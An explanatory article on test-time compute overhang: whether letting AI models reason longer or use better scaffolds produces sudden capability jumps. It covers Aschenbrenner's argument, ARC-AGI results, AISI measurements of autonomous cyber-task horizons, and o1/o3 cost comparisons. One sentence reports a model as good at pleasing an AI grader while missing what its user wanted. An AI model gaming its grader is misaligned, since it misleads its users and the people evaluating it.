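# Test-time compute overhang and sudden capability jumps from letting AI think longer

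## What a test-time compute overhang is

A test-time compute overhang is the additional ability an AI model could show if it made good use of much more computation on each task than it does now. Test-time compute, also called inference compute, is the computation a model uses while working on a task, as opposed to the computation used to train it. Much of the debate goes back to *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. He argued that OpenAI's GPT-4 had a very large overhang. If he was right, an existing model might quickly become much more capable. That would affect warning time, the interval between the first visible sign of a dangerous capability and its practical use.

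### Tokens, samples, scaffolds and training

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It calculates a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. For a given model, each new token takes a similar amount of computation, so the simplest way to use more test-time compute is to have the model write more before it answers. Researchers call this written reasoning a chain of thought.

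A language model usually chooses each token partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers on different tries. Testers use this by sampling many answers and keeping either the most common one or one that passes an automatic check. Google's Minerva model, for example, scored 50.3% on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, when testers kept the most common of 64 sampled answers to each problem.

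A scaffold is software built around a model to help it plan, call tools, run tests and retry, and to coordinate several copies of it. One copy might draft a plan, another propose solutions and a third criticise them. Elicitation is testers' effort to get the best performance from a model, often by writing a better scaffold or allowing a larger compute budget.

Unlike any of this, training alters the model. Developers first train a base model to predict the next token across a huge body of text (pretraining), then train it further (post-training). One post-training method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, each attempt is scored, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

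Writers on this subject count in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of 10 and two OOMs are a factor of 100. A factor of 30 is about 1.5 OOMs.

### Older meanings of "overhang"

The word "overhang" already had a history in AI forecasting, and its older meanings still cause confusion. *Hardware overhang* (2018), a page by the forecasting research group AI Impacts, uses the term for a situation in which there is enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems before anyone has written the software for them. *Computing Overhang*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate takes place, gives an example of how much algorithms can matter. A benchmark problem in production planning became about 43 million times faster to solve between 1988 and 2003. Better hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000, and better algorithms for the remaining factor of 43,000.

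"Compute overhang" can also refer to the number of copies of a model that a developer could run. Training a model takes far more hardware than running it, so a developer that has just finished training one has enough chips to run a vast number of copies. In the forum post *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, devrandom (2024) estimated this number for Meta's Llama 3 70B. Meta trained the model on a cluster of about 24,000 graphics processors. Each processor can generate about 2,000 tokens a second, so if each copy needs 40 tokens a second, one processor can serve 50 copies. The whole cluster could then run about 1.2 million copies at once. To devrandom, this suggests a faster takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. Several commenters doubted that a million copies together would be much smarter than one.

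Other writers use "overhang" differently. In *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020), the researcher Andy Jones used it to mean an ability to build far stronger systems that nobody had used because nobody had noticed it. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) uses it mainly for how quickly leading labs could scale up training. The March 2023 forum post *Taboo "compute overhang"* recommended avoiding the term or defining it at every use.

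A test-time compute overhang is about how well one model does on one problem, and it could exist even if every available chip were already serving customers. The meanings overlap in practice, since hardware that could run a million copies could also run long reasoning. At devrandom's 40 tokens a second, one copy writes a million tokens in about seven hours.

### Aschenbrenner's argument

The argument appears in the essay's first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means a system that can do the whole job of an AI researcher or engineer. It starts from the claim that GPT-4, as of mid-2024, could use only hundreds of tokens coherently in a chain of thought. Newer models could take in very long texts, but they lost track or got stuck when writing at length. Aschenbrenner offers this as an observation, without citing a measurement.

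He then converts tokens into human time, assuming a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute and works 40 hours a week. The following table shows the results.

| Tokens used on a problem | Equivalent human working time | Test-time compute relative to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | A few minutes | Where ChatGPT stood in 2024 |
| Thousands | Half an hour | +1 OOM |
| Tens of thousands | Half a workday | +2 OOMs |
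| Hundreds of thousands | A workweek | +3 OOMs |
| Millions | Multiple months | +4 OOMs |

The arithmetic is correct. A 40-hour week at 100 tokens a minute comes to 240,000 tokens, so three million tokens take twelve and a half weeks. But the table counts only a person's inner monologue. An engineer who spends three months on a project also runs tests, waits for results, asks colleagues questions and remembers what went wrong months earlier. Aschenbrenner knew that models lacked much of this, and he lists long-term memory and computer use among the things they could not yet manage.

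Aschenbrenner's next premise is that time matters enormously. A scientist with only five minutes for each problem would make no breakthroughs, and a programmer with five minutes could write a skeleton function but not a finished system. He concludes that a model able to use millions of tokens would make a very large jump in capability, even if it were no smarter per token. The argument is persuasive for people because they can make use of months of extra time. For a model, it depends on whether later tokens keep improving the work, and by his own account GPT-4's did not.

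The argument therefore depends on the last premise, that teaching a model to use the extra tokens might be easy. Aschenbrenner thinks relatively small algorithmic gains could be enough. He suggests that "a small amount of RL" (reinforcement learning) might teach a model to notice its errors, make plans and search over possible solutions, since it already has most of the raw ability. He hedges this premise more than the others, and it is the one that would put the overhang in the near future.

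### The exchange rate from Hex

Aschenbrenner estimates the size of the jump using a result from board games. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) studied Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a rhombic board, each trying to connect their own two sides. Jones trained about 200 models with AlphaZero, a method that learns a game only by playing against itself. An AlphaZero player combines a neural network, which suggests promising moves, with a tree search, which looks ahead through possible continuations. The number of positions in the tree, called nodes, determines how much computation goes into a move.

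Jones used 64 search nodes during training and varied the number from 1 to 512 at test time. On the 9×9 board, models with ten times more training compute could reach the same playing strength with about 15 times less test-time compute. About 1.2 OOMs of extra search can therefore make up for one OOM less training (15 ≈ 10^1.18). This surprised Jones, who had expected search at test time to require much less compute than training. He explains that search only has to find a good move for the current position, whereas training has to improve play across all positions.

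For a language model, going from hundreds of tokens to millions adds 4 OOMs of test-time compute. Dividing 4 by 1.2 gives about 3.3, which Aschenbrenner rounds down to 3 OOMs of pretraining. He likens this to the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. That fits his other figures, since he estimates that raw training compute grew by 1.5 to 2 OOMs between those two models and guesses that better algorithms contributed about as much again, for a total of 3 to 4.

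The argument is weak where it applies a ratio from a board game to open-ended work. A Hex program has the exact rules and can play out any line of moves without error, and each game ends with a clear winner. A model drafting a legal argument or designing an experiment has none of these advantages, and it may be unable to identify the better of its own two drafts. Aschenbrenner writes only about what would follow if a similar relationship held.

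Even within Hex, the data cover only about 2.7 OOMs, from 1 to 512 nodes, short of the 4 he needs. Jones also found that each model's capability curve, which plots its score against the test-time compute it may use, is S-shaped. It is nearly flat at first, then steep, then flat again. AlphaZero also used search throughout its training, so its network developed alongside search, while GPT-4 had no comparable training in long reasoning.

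Later work on language models gives a similar ratio, with more caveats. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compared models on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. To score 70%, models in one band of training compute used about 1.6 million tokens, while those in a band ten times higher used about 111,000. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 OOMs, but the token counts differ by a factor of about 14, which is nearer 1.2 OOMs and almost exactly the Hex figure. The agreement may be partly luck, since these figures count tokens rather than computation, and a smaller model uses less computation per token. The gain per extra token also varied a good deal with the task. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger of two OpenAI models gained about five times as much per extra token as the smaller, but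 on tau2-bench, a test of tool use, the smaller one gained more.

Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, estimates that one extra OOM of inference is often equivalent to 0.5 to 1 OOM of pretraining. At that rate, Aschenbrenner's 4 OOMs of inference would match 2 to 4 OOMs of pretraining. *Train once, deploy many*, by the research group Epoch AI, adds that inference can substitute for pretraining only over a limited span, often a few OOMs, beyond which returns diminish. The ratio therefore looks reasonable for language models, but applying it across four OOMs at once is much harder to defend.

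Jones also wondered whether performance would spike at some level of training compute or some board size, as if a model had hit on a key insight, but found no such spike. Aschenbrenner does not discuss this result. If language models behave the same way, an abrupt jump must come from an abrupt change in how much compute someone gives the model or how well the model can use it.

### "A new kind of training"

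Aschenbrenner explains in a footnote that GPT-4 could not yet work for a long time on its own because a model trained on internet text has had little chance to learn how. The internet contains hardly any records of a person's complete reasoning over a month on a project. He writes that unlocking this skill "will require a new kind of training".

Someone with a copy of GPT-4 and unlimited money in June 2024 could not have gotten months of useful thought from the model just by letting it run. They would first have had to train it to reason at length, which requires the right methods, data and staff. OpenAI trained o1 to reason in this way and released it later in 2024.

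The main text is easy to read differently because Aschenbrenner classes the overhang as "unhobbling", his word for changes that let a base model use abilities it already has. His examples of past unhobbling gains are of quite different kinds, as shown in the last column below, which is an addition to his list.

| Change | Figure Aschenbrenner cites | Source of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings | Human raters liked a small model with it as well as one over 100 times larger without it | Further training |
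| Chain of thought | Worth over 10 times more effective training compute on maths and reasoning | More spending on an unchanged model |
| Scaffolding | GPT-3.5 with a simple scaffold beat plain GPT-4 on coding problems; GPT-4 rose from about 2% to 14–23% on real software tasks inside Devin, a coding agent | Better software |
| Tools such as a web browser or a way to run code | None | Mostly better software |
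| Context length, the amount of text a model can take in | From 2,000 tokens (GPT-3) to 32,000 (GPT-4) to over a million (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | New or retrained models |
| Better post-training of GPT-4 | From about 50% to 72% on MATH, and from about 40% to 50% on GPQA | Further training |

He also cites totals that combine these. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, saw scores on its agent tasks rise from 5% with the GPT-4 base model to 20% with the version OpenAI released, and then to nearly 40% with better post-training, tools and scaffolds. Nobody can tell from the last figure alone how much of the gain an outsider with only the released model could have achieved.

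That difference determines what kind of sudden jump is possible. The most alarming possibility is a jump from spending more on an unchanged model, because anyone with access and money could raise the budget overnight, with no new release to alert others. But testers can also raise the budget, so they can measure in advance how capability changes with spending, up to the most they can afford.

Even if a model doesn't change, its capabilities could jump months after release when somebody publishes a better scaffold, the software around the model. The jump could then spread as fast as people can copy the code. Earlier testing gives less protection against this kind of jump because evaluators can't test a scaffold that hasn't been written yet.

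Further training supports a narrower claim because it requires considerable skill and access to the model's parameters. The jump would normally happen inside a lab and reach the public as a new model. Outsiders might see a sharp break between releases while the lab's own staff saw a gradual rise. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the consequences for governance depend crucially on whether labs use extra inference compute to serve users or as part of a more complex training programme. Aschenbrenner's overhang mainly involves further training, at least at first. Once a lab has taught a model to reason at length, users can get more ability from it by paying for more tokens, and an overnight jump becomes possible for that model.

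Aschenbrenner predicts a different kind of discontinuity, which he calls a "sonic boom". Companies must do a lot of tedious work to fit a half-capable model into their business, and he expects that many won't have finished by the time a far more capable one arrives. The later model would effectively be a remote worker and would need little integration. The economic value of AI could then jump somewhat discontinuously, even if its underlying ability had grown steadily.

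## What an unchanged model gains from more compute and better scaffolds

### GPT-4o on ARC-AGI

In June 2024, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research tested how much more he could get from OpenAI's GPT-4o without retraining it. He used ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver must apply that rule to a new grid. *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (Greenblatt, 2024) reports a score of 50% on 100 puzzles from the public test set. Earlier work had reached 34% on a similar set.

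For each puzzle, GPT-4o first wrote about 5,000 Python programs, each an attempt at the hidden rule. Greenblatt's software ran them on the example pairs. It then took the 12 most promising failures, showed GPT-4o what each had produced, and asked for about 3,000 corrections in total. Finally, it kept the programs that reproduced every example and submitted their three most common answers.

Sampling alone added about 3 percentage points for each doubling of the number of programs. Revision added much more, raising the score from 37% to 50% by fixing about a fifth of the puzzles that the first drafts failed. Greenblatt estimates that matching that score without revision would have taken about 100,000 samples per puzzle with his best prompt and about 1.5 million with his first. He used about 8,000. Revision therefore reduced the compute needed by a factor of roughly 12, and better prompts reduced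 it by a further factor of 15. Drawing more samples looks inefficient by comparison, since he estimates that reaching 70% would take about 2 million per puzzle even with revision, some 250 times as many as he used.

These are extrapolations from a trend that must eventually level off, since no score can exceed 100%. The comparison with earlier work is also weaker than it first looked. The earlier method's 34% came from a private test set, and a commenter pointed out that it scored 52% on the public one. Greenblatt agreed that he wouldn't have claimed a record if he had known this, though the earlier method may have been overfitted to the public puzzles. He had also used over 1,000 times more compute per puzzle than earlier work.

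Critics objected that Greenblatt had supplied much of the intelligence himself. He spent six days writing worked examples, designing the search and finding ways to show the grids as text, because GPT-4o's vision barely worked on the larger ones. The critics were partly right, since GPT-4o did not devise the search. But a search through 8,000 random Python programs would find nothing, so the programs GPT-4o wrote must already have been close to the right rule. For the question of an overhang, the six days matter more than who gets the credit, because nobody could get this performance from GPT-4o until a skilled person had done that work. Greenblatt then put the code online, but he doubted that gains of this kind on ARC-AGI would carry over to more realistic tasks.

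### Larger budgets on seven benchmarks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has since measured the effect of inference compute more systematically. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models in the same simple scaffold on five benchmarks. They also reanalysed AISI's existing data on two sets of hacking tasks.

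In the five main benchmarks, a model could use 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt and submit up to 999 answers. When its working text passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary. In half the runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer was right (on HealthBench, how many points it had earned), and in the other half it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved. The table shows the average gain, in percentage points, from the top of the usual published budget range to the largest budget in the study.

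| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget | Gain with feedback | Gain without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.9 | 11.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 15.5 | 8.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
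| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems and varied widely between models. Performance on the two software benchmarks rose little because their usual budgets are already large. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a blog post about the same research, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on them by about 25%. On HealthBench, every model levelled off within the usual budget, even though that budget is tiny.

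The scoring somewhat inflates all these results. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any of its answers was right, even if the model had no feedback and went on to submit something worse. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then abandoned it.

Newer models generally did better at large token budgets, but they did not always gain more from extra tokens. Their gain from each tenfold increase in tokens was clearly larger on FrontierMath, TerminalBench and one set of hacking tasks. On the other three benchmarks in that comparison, a model's release date made little difference to the gain. Further training therefore seems to increase how much models gain from extra tokens in some kinds of work.

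### From two hours to fourteen

AISI found a particularly large effect in cybersecurity. It measures a model's time horizon, defined here as how long an expert human would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. According to AISI, raising the budget twentyfold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, lengthens the horizon of the best models about sevenfold, from about 2 hours to about 14. Among models released over the past year, the horizon also appears to grow about 60% faster when AISI estimates it at the larger budget. Such a difference would shorten a doubling time of eight months to five.

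The 14-hour figure is uncertain because it is longer than any task in the suite. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the longest task takes an expert 12 hours and that only six tasks take eight hours or more.

The evidence for a gain in success rate is stronger. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 post on joint work with the security company Irregular, found that each doubling of tokens added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. About 8% of the tasks went unsolved until the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. With the limit at 50 million, an average run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60, so nearly anyone could afford the same increase.

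Even when each doubling of compute brings the same gain, each further gain takes twice as much compute as the last. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested how long such gains last, using four agent systems on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It measured progress in Elo points, the units of the chess rating system, and compared long runs with starting again many times and keeping the best result. If one side has ten times as many independent tries as the other, the best result is ten times as likely to come from that side. Odds of ten to one equal 400 Elo points, so restarting adds 400 points for every tenfold increase in budget.

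Several agents beat that rate at smaller budgets because they could build on their earlier work. By the largest budgets, every agent's average gain across the benchmarks had fallen below 400. All of them were still improving, but running new attempts would have improved results more than lengthening existing ones. The curves show no sign of a threshold beyond which a model's performance suddenly jumps.

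### How many tokens a week of work takes

At the 100 tokens a minute in Aschenbrenner's table, an hour of human work corresponds to 6,000 tokens and a 40-hour week to 240,000. AISI looked at the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each of 289 software and hacking tasks, and estimated that an hour-long task takes millions of tokens and a week's work takes billions. Aschenbrenner equated millions of tokens with months of work, but by AISI's estimates they cover about an hour.

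Part of the gap exists because Aschenbrenner counts only thoughts, while AISI's budgets include everything a model reads and writes. An agent rereads its working text at every step, so if it takes 200 steps and each adds 500 tokens, it ends with 100,000 tokens of text but has processed about 10 million.

In this example, re-reading multiplies the token count by about 100. That could explain most of the gap for an hour-long task, where AISI's figure is at least 160 times Aschenbrenner's. For a week's work the gap is about 4,000-fold, and re-reading can't easily explain all of it, because scaffolds like AISI's shorten the text once it gets too long. AISI's figures are only rough orders of magnitude, and week-long tasks are well beyond its hacking suite. Even so, the figures suggest that Aschenbrenner's table greatly understates how many tokens long tasks take.

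### One model, two scaffolds

A better scaffold can raise a score while using less compute. ARC-AGI-3, a 2026 successor to the puzzles Greenblatt used, puts a model into small games without telling it the rules or the goal. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, which runs the test, compares two scaffolds around the same model. The standard scaffold carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long conversations.

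| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Adapted scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

The reasoning-effort setting mattered a great deal with the standard scaffold but hardly at all with the adapted one. On games the model solved with both, the adapted scaffold also used 49% fewer tokens.

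The gap remained in November, when the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on the adapted one. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes these figures from ARC Prize.

The adapted scaffold gives the model back its own earlier reasoning, which the standard scaffold discards. It adds no knowledge of the games, and Greenblatt's method for GPT-4o contained far more human insight into the puzzles. The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, therefore overstates the role of the scaffold (or "harness"). But testing Astra only with the standard scaffold at low effort would have produced a score of 17.5% for a model that could score 98%.

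### Why checkable tasks gain most

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each try, the chance of at least one correct answer in 300 independent tries is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. A program that can check the answers can then pick out a correct one. Otherwise, the user has 300 answers, of which about three are right, and the most common one may well be wrong.

Checking also helps within a single long run. An agent with a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake at each step has less than a 1% chance of getting through 500 steps. If tests reveal each mistake in time to fix it, the agent can keep going.

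The AISI study has direct evidence of this. On Humanity's Last Exam, where models had no tools for checking their work, repeated answers added 25.2 points when the scaffold gave feedback on which were right and only 9.3 when it didn't. On FrontierMath, where models could run code, McFadyen and colleagues found no significant benefit from feedback. Models had some unused ability even on HealthBench. When the researchers split the budget into ten separate attempts, the chance that at least one passed a middling score rose from 50% to 78%, though a user would have needed some way to recognise the better answers.

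In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026), Greenblatt describes giving AI agents much larger tasks, two software projects that would take 3 to 30 person-years. After he spent an hour or two writing instructions, the agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, with occasional reminders to keep going. The scaffold had them write tests and then improve the software against those tests. The code was low quality, and he does not say what the projects were, so nobody else can check the estimate.

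Greenblatt concluded from this and similar demonstrations that the "scaffolding overhang" on very large tasks was larger than he had thought. He estimates that on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, the time horizon at 50% reliability is about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks. He had expected it to be about 4 times longer. But he attributes most of that gap to the kind of task and a smaller part to scaffolding. He also thinks the horizon at 90% reliability is much shorter.

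He gives two reasons for the advantage of checkable work. Companies can train on it more easily, because a program can score each attempt, and a finished model can keep testing and correcting its own work. The first requires further training and only the second applies to an unchanged model, so his factor of 20 combines both effects.

Poor judgment was the main remaining limit. On a hard AI research problem with a clear score, the agents made perhaps a few days to a week of progress. They were bad at finding ideas and deciding which to pursue, and mostly made small adjustments. More compute can make up for some of this by letting an agent be more thorough, but Greenblatt found that this often meant doing a lot of low-value work.

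### Have the gains spread?

In *A Bear Case*, Thane Ruthenis (2025), who writes on LessWrong, predicted that test-time compute and reinforcement learning would "not meaningfully generalize beyond domains with easy verification". He thought longer reasoning might help in other domains, but only by a fixed amount. He also expected that chains of thought millions of tokens long would not lead to AI solving mathematics.

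The first part has held up fairly well. HealthBench scores levelled off early, and Greenblatt thinks taste and judgment are improving much more slowly than agents' general ability. Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems and good at pleasing an AI grader, but bad at working out what its user wanted. Marcus (2026) also suspects, in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, that the model does best where its answers can be verified. Most of this evidence is expert impression, though, and HealthBench is one benchmark, run in one scaffold. The 8.3-point gain on Humanity's Last Exam without feedback suggests that extra compute can help a little even when a model can't easily check its answers.

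Ruthenis was much less accurate about AI's progress in the checkable domains. He wrote that software agents broke down once a codebase became complex enough, but a year later Greenblatt's agents were doing months of work. In mathematics, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and says the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems. Ruthenis had allowed for this possibility, writing that if AI solved mathematics, he would not know how to estimate the consequences and the rest of his predictions might no longer hold.

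The ARC-AGI-3 results also count against his view that models would fail outside the environments they had trained on, since each game was unfamiliar. This evidence is limited because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, and ARC Prize itself warns that they don't capture the open-endedness of the real world. Longer thinking alone also doesn't explain the progress since 2025. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to advances in pretraining and reinforcement learning as well, and an unchanged model from early 2025 would not have reached these scores just by running longer.

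## Whether o1 and o3 were sudden jumps

OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 and announced o3 three months later. In that time, the top ARC-AGI score of OpenAI's models rose from 32% to 88%, and the best score on FrontierMath rose from 2% to 25%. This could look like the release of the overhang Aschenbrenner had described in June.

### How to recognise a jump

A sudden jump is a gain well above trend at the same cost per task, so a higher score that comes with higher spending does not by itself show one. Suppose a model solves 30% of a set of puzzles at $1 each and 50% at $100 each. A new model that solves 50% at $100 each has only matched a point on the old model's capability curve, a result anyone could already have bought. If it solves 50% at $1 each, the curve has moved up.

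Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), another essay by Ord, estimates how quickly the cost of a given result falls. It starts from Epoch AI's estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed about threefold each year. Compute itself also gets about 1.4 times cheaper each year, so the total cost falls by a factor of about 4 a year. At that rate, a given score should become about 1.4 times cheaper in three months, and the hundredfold saving in the example would take more than three years. Ord warns that Epoch's estimate comes from progress in training, and that progress in inference could be faster or slower.

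### The results

OpenAI's announcement of o1 included a chart of the model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students. Accuracy rose in a straight line against the logarithm of test-time compute, so each tenfold increase in compute added about the same number of percentage points. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axis, but Ord estimates that compute increased by a factor of 100 as accuracy rose from about 20% to about 80%. He also points out that repeated guessing produces a similar line, so the shape alone can't show that o1 used its compute well.

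On ARC-AGI, o1 was much less impressive. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o1-preview, an early version of o1, scored 21.2% on the public puzzles. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21% and GPT-4o scored 9%. But o1-preview took 4.2 minutes per puzzle, while the other two took 0.3 minutes. Time is only a rough guide to cost, but it's hard to see any gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet at equal cost.

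o3 did far better. The table shows its results on 100 puzzles that the organisers do not publish, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). The full version of o1 had scored between 25% and 32%, depending on its compute setting.

| Samples per puzzle | Score | Tokens per puzzle | Time per puzzle | Estimated cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | 335,000 | 1.3 minutes | $26 |
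| 1,024 | 87.5% | 57 million | 13.8 minutes | $4,560 |

Both rows describe the same model. Each sample used about 56,000 tokens in both runs, so o3 used the extra compute to make more attempts, not to think longer. About 170 times more compute added 12 points, or roughly 5 points for each tenfold increase. This gain is movement along a capability curve, so any jump must lie between o1's 32% and o3's 75.7%.

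On FrontierMath, o1-preview solved about 2% of the problems on the first attempt and about 6% within eight attempts. o3 solved 25.2% on the first attempt. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, had not expected a model to reach 25% until about the end of 2025. If each further eightfold increase in attempts had tripled o1-preview's score again, it would have needed about 120 attempts to reach 25%, plus some way to recognise the right answers. Whether o3's score counts as a jump therefore depends on whether o3 used much less compute than those 120 attempts would have.

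OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train both o1 and o3 to reason, so neither shows an old model improving without further training. Ord estimates that o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1. OpenAI also trained o3 on 75% of ARC-AGI's public training puzzles. One of its researchers said that these puzzles made up a tiny fraction of the training data and that the company did no further tuning for the test. ARC Prize had not tested a version of o3 trained without them.

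The size of the puzzles may also have exaggerated the rise. The researcher Mike Bober-Irizar found that language models, unlike people, do much worse on larger grids. When he enlarged the puzzles without changing their solutions, o1-mini solved 80% fewer of them. If o3 was the first model able to read the larger grids reliably, a fairly steady improvement in handling long inputs could have produced an abrupt rise in the score.

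### A step that OpenAI could not keep repeating

The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought the three-month gap was misleading. OpenAI had safety-tested o1-preview before releasing it, but announced o3 when its safety testing was only beginning. He estimated the real gap at closer to four or five months, which he still found "scary fast".

He also thought much of the gain came from spending over $1,000 per task to run o3. Few tasks justify $10,000 for a slow and possibly unreliable answer, so OpenAI could not raise spending like this many more times. Because training models to reason was new, researchers were still finding the easy improvements. He expected a similar improvement from o3 to o4 to take substantially longer, unless o3 was good enough to speed up the research.

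The ARC-AGI scores only partly support him. The best score for o3 was 56 points higher than o1's, but about 44 of those points came in the run that cost $26 a puzzle. Spending thousands of dollars added only the other 12. His argument about cost is stronger for the headline 87.5% than for o3 as a whole.

### Comparing the models at equal cost

Ord objected that nobody had published a comparison of o1 and o3 at the same inference cost. Even the cheaper o3 run used over 10 times as much compute as the cheapest o1 run, and the more expensive one used over 1,000 times as much. If costs fall fourfold each year, a thousandfold reduction takes about five years. In his Forethought essay, Ord therefore treats the 87.5% score as a preview of what might be affordable around 2030, and says it would be a mistake to count it as three months of progress.

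He did see some real improvement from o1-preview to the full o1, which seemed to reach a given score at about a third of the cost. OpenAI released the two models less than three months apart, and on trend the cost would have fallen by a factor of only 1.4 in that time. This is a modest jump by the equal-cost test, though the estimate rests on lines drawn through a few noisy points. He could not tell whether o3 was a jump, because its results did not overlap with o1's.

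OpenAI later published charts that did overlap. Ord used them to estimate that o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3 to perform equally well. The full versions came out four months apart, so the trend would predict a factor of about 1.6. So o3 again beat the trend, but by far less than the headline scores suggested.

Such comparisons are easier in tokens than in dollars, because the price of a token can change while the model's results stay the same. ARC Prize first priced o3 at about $20 a puzzle for the cheaper run and over $3,000 for the expensive one. In March 2025 it switched to the prices of o1-pro, a costlier OpenAI model. One line of its table still uses those prices, about $600 per million tokens, at which the expensive run would cost $34,000 a puzzle, ten times the original estimate. In December 2025 ARC Prize switched again, to $80 per million tokens, which lowered the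 figure to $4,560.

Compared with GPT-4o, o3 looks much more like a sudden jump. On ARC-AGI's public puzzles, it scored 82.8% with about 280,000 tokens per puzzle. Greenblatt's extrapolation from six months earlier implied that GPT-4o would need about 2 million sampled programs per puzzle to reach even 70%. At only 100 tokens per program, that would be 200 million tokens, or roughly 700 times as many as o3 used. Even if each o3 token cost ten times as much as a GPT-4o token, GPT-4o would still have cost about 70 times as much per puzzle. The extrapolation goes far beyond the data, and o3 had trained on similar puzzles, but a gap this large is hard to explain by the usual fourfold improvement a year.

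### What reinforcement learning buys

In October 2025 Ord argued that most of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from longer reasoning. A model trained this way does somewhat better with the same number of tokens, but it can also make good use of many more, about 30 times as many in one of his examples. On a set of practice AIME problems, he attributed 4 percentage points of the gain to better reasoning at a fixed length and 45 to longer reasoning. He acknowledged that fitting a straight line exaggerates the difference.

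He then compared two charts from OpenAI's o1 announcement. A hundredfold increase in test-time compute raised AIME accuracy from about 20% to 80%, but a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The slope for reinforcement learning was about half as steep, so a gain that takes 100 times more inference would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. A chart from the o3 launch fitted this fairly well: 10,000 times more reinforcement learning raised accuracy from about 26% to 88%.

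Labs could afford such poor returns because they initially spent very little on reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total cost of training by only about 9%. Once it costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached that point in July 2025. Ord concluded that the cheap gains were nearly over and that labs would have to rely more on inference, which costs money every time someone uses the model.

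On this account, o1 and o3 came from a period when progress was unusually cheap, which labs could not repeat. The argument is weaker as a forecast, because it estimates its slopes mainly from a few charts of one kind of mathematics problem and assumes that training methods won't improve much. The training still mattered, since the longer reasoning depended on it.

### Larger tasks or higher relative cost

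The cost per task can rise because models are completing larger tasks, not just because they are brute-forcing better results. Greenblatt makes this distinction in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, a February 2026 post on Redwood Research's blog, and notes that larger tasks would also cost more if a person did them. He reserves "inference scaling" for gains that come from spending more relative to the cost of a person doing the same task.

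Suppose a person costs $100 an hour. The figures below are invented to show the difference.

| Case | Longest task completed | Cost of a person | Cost of the model | Model's cost as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 hour | $100 | $5 | 5% |
| New model, larger tasks at the same rate | 10 hours | $1,000 | $50 | 5% |
| New model, more compute relative to a person | 2 hours | $200 | $100 | 50% |
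| The same increase again | 4 hours | $400 | $2,000 | 500% |

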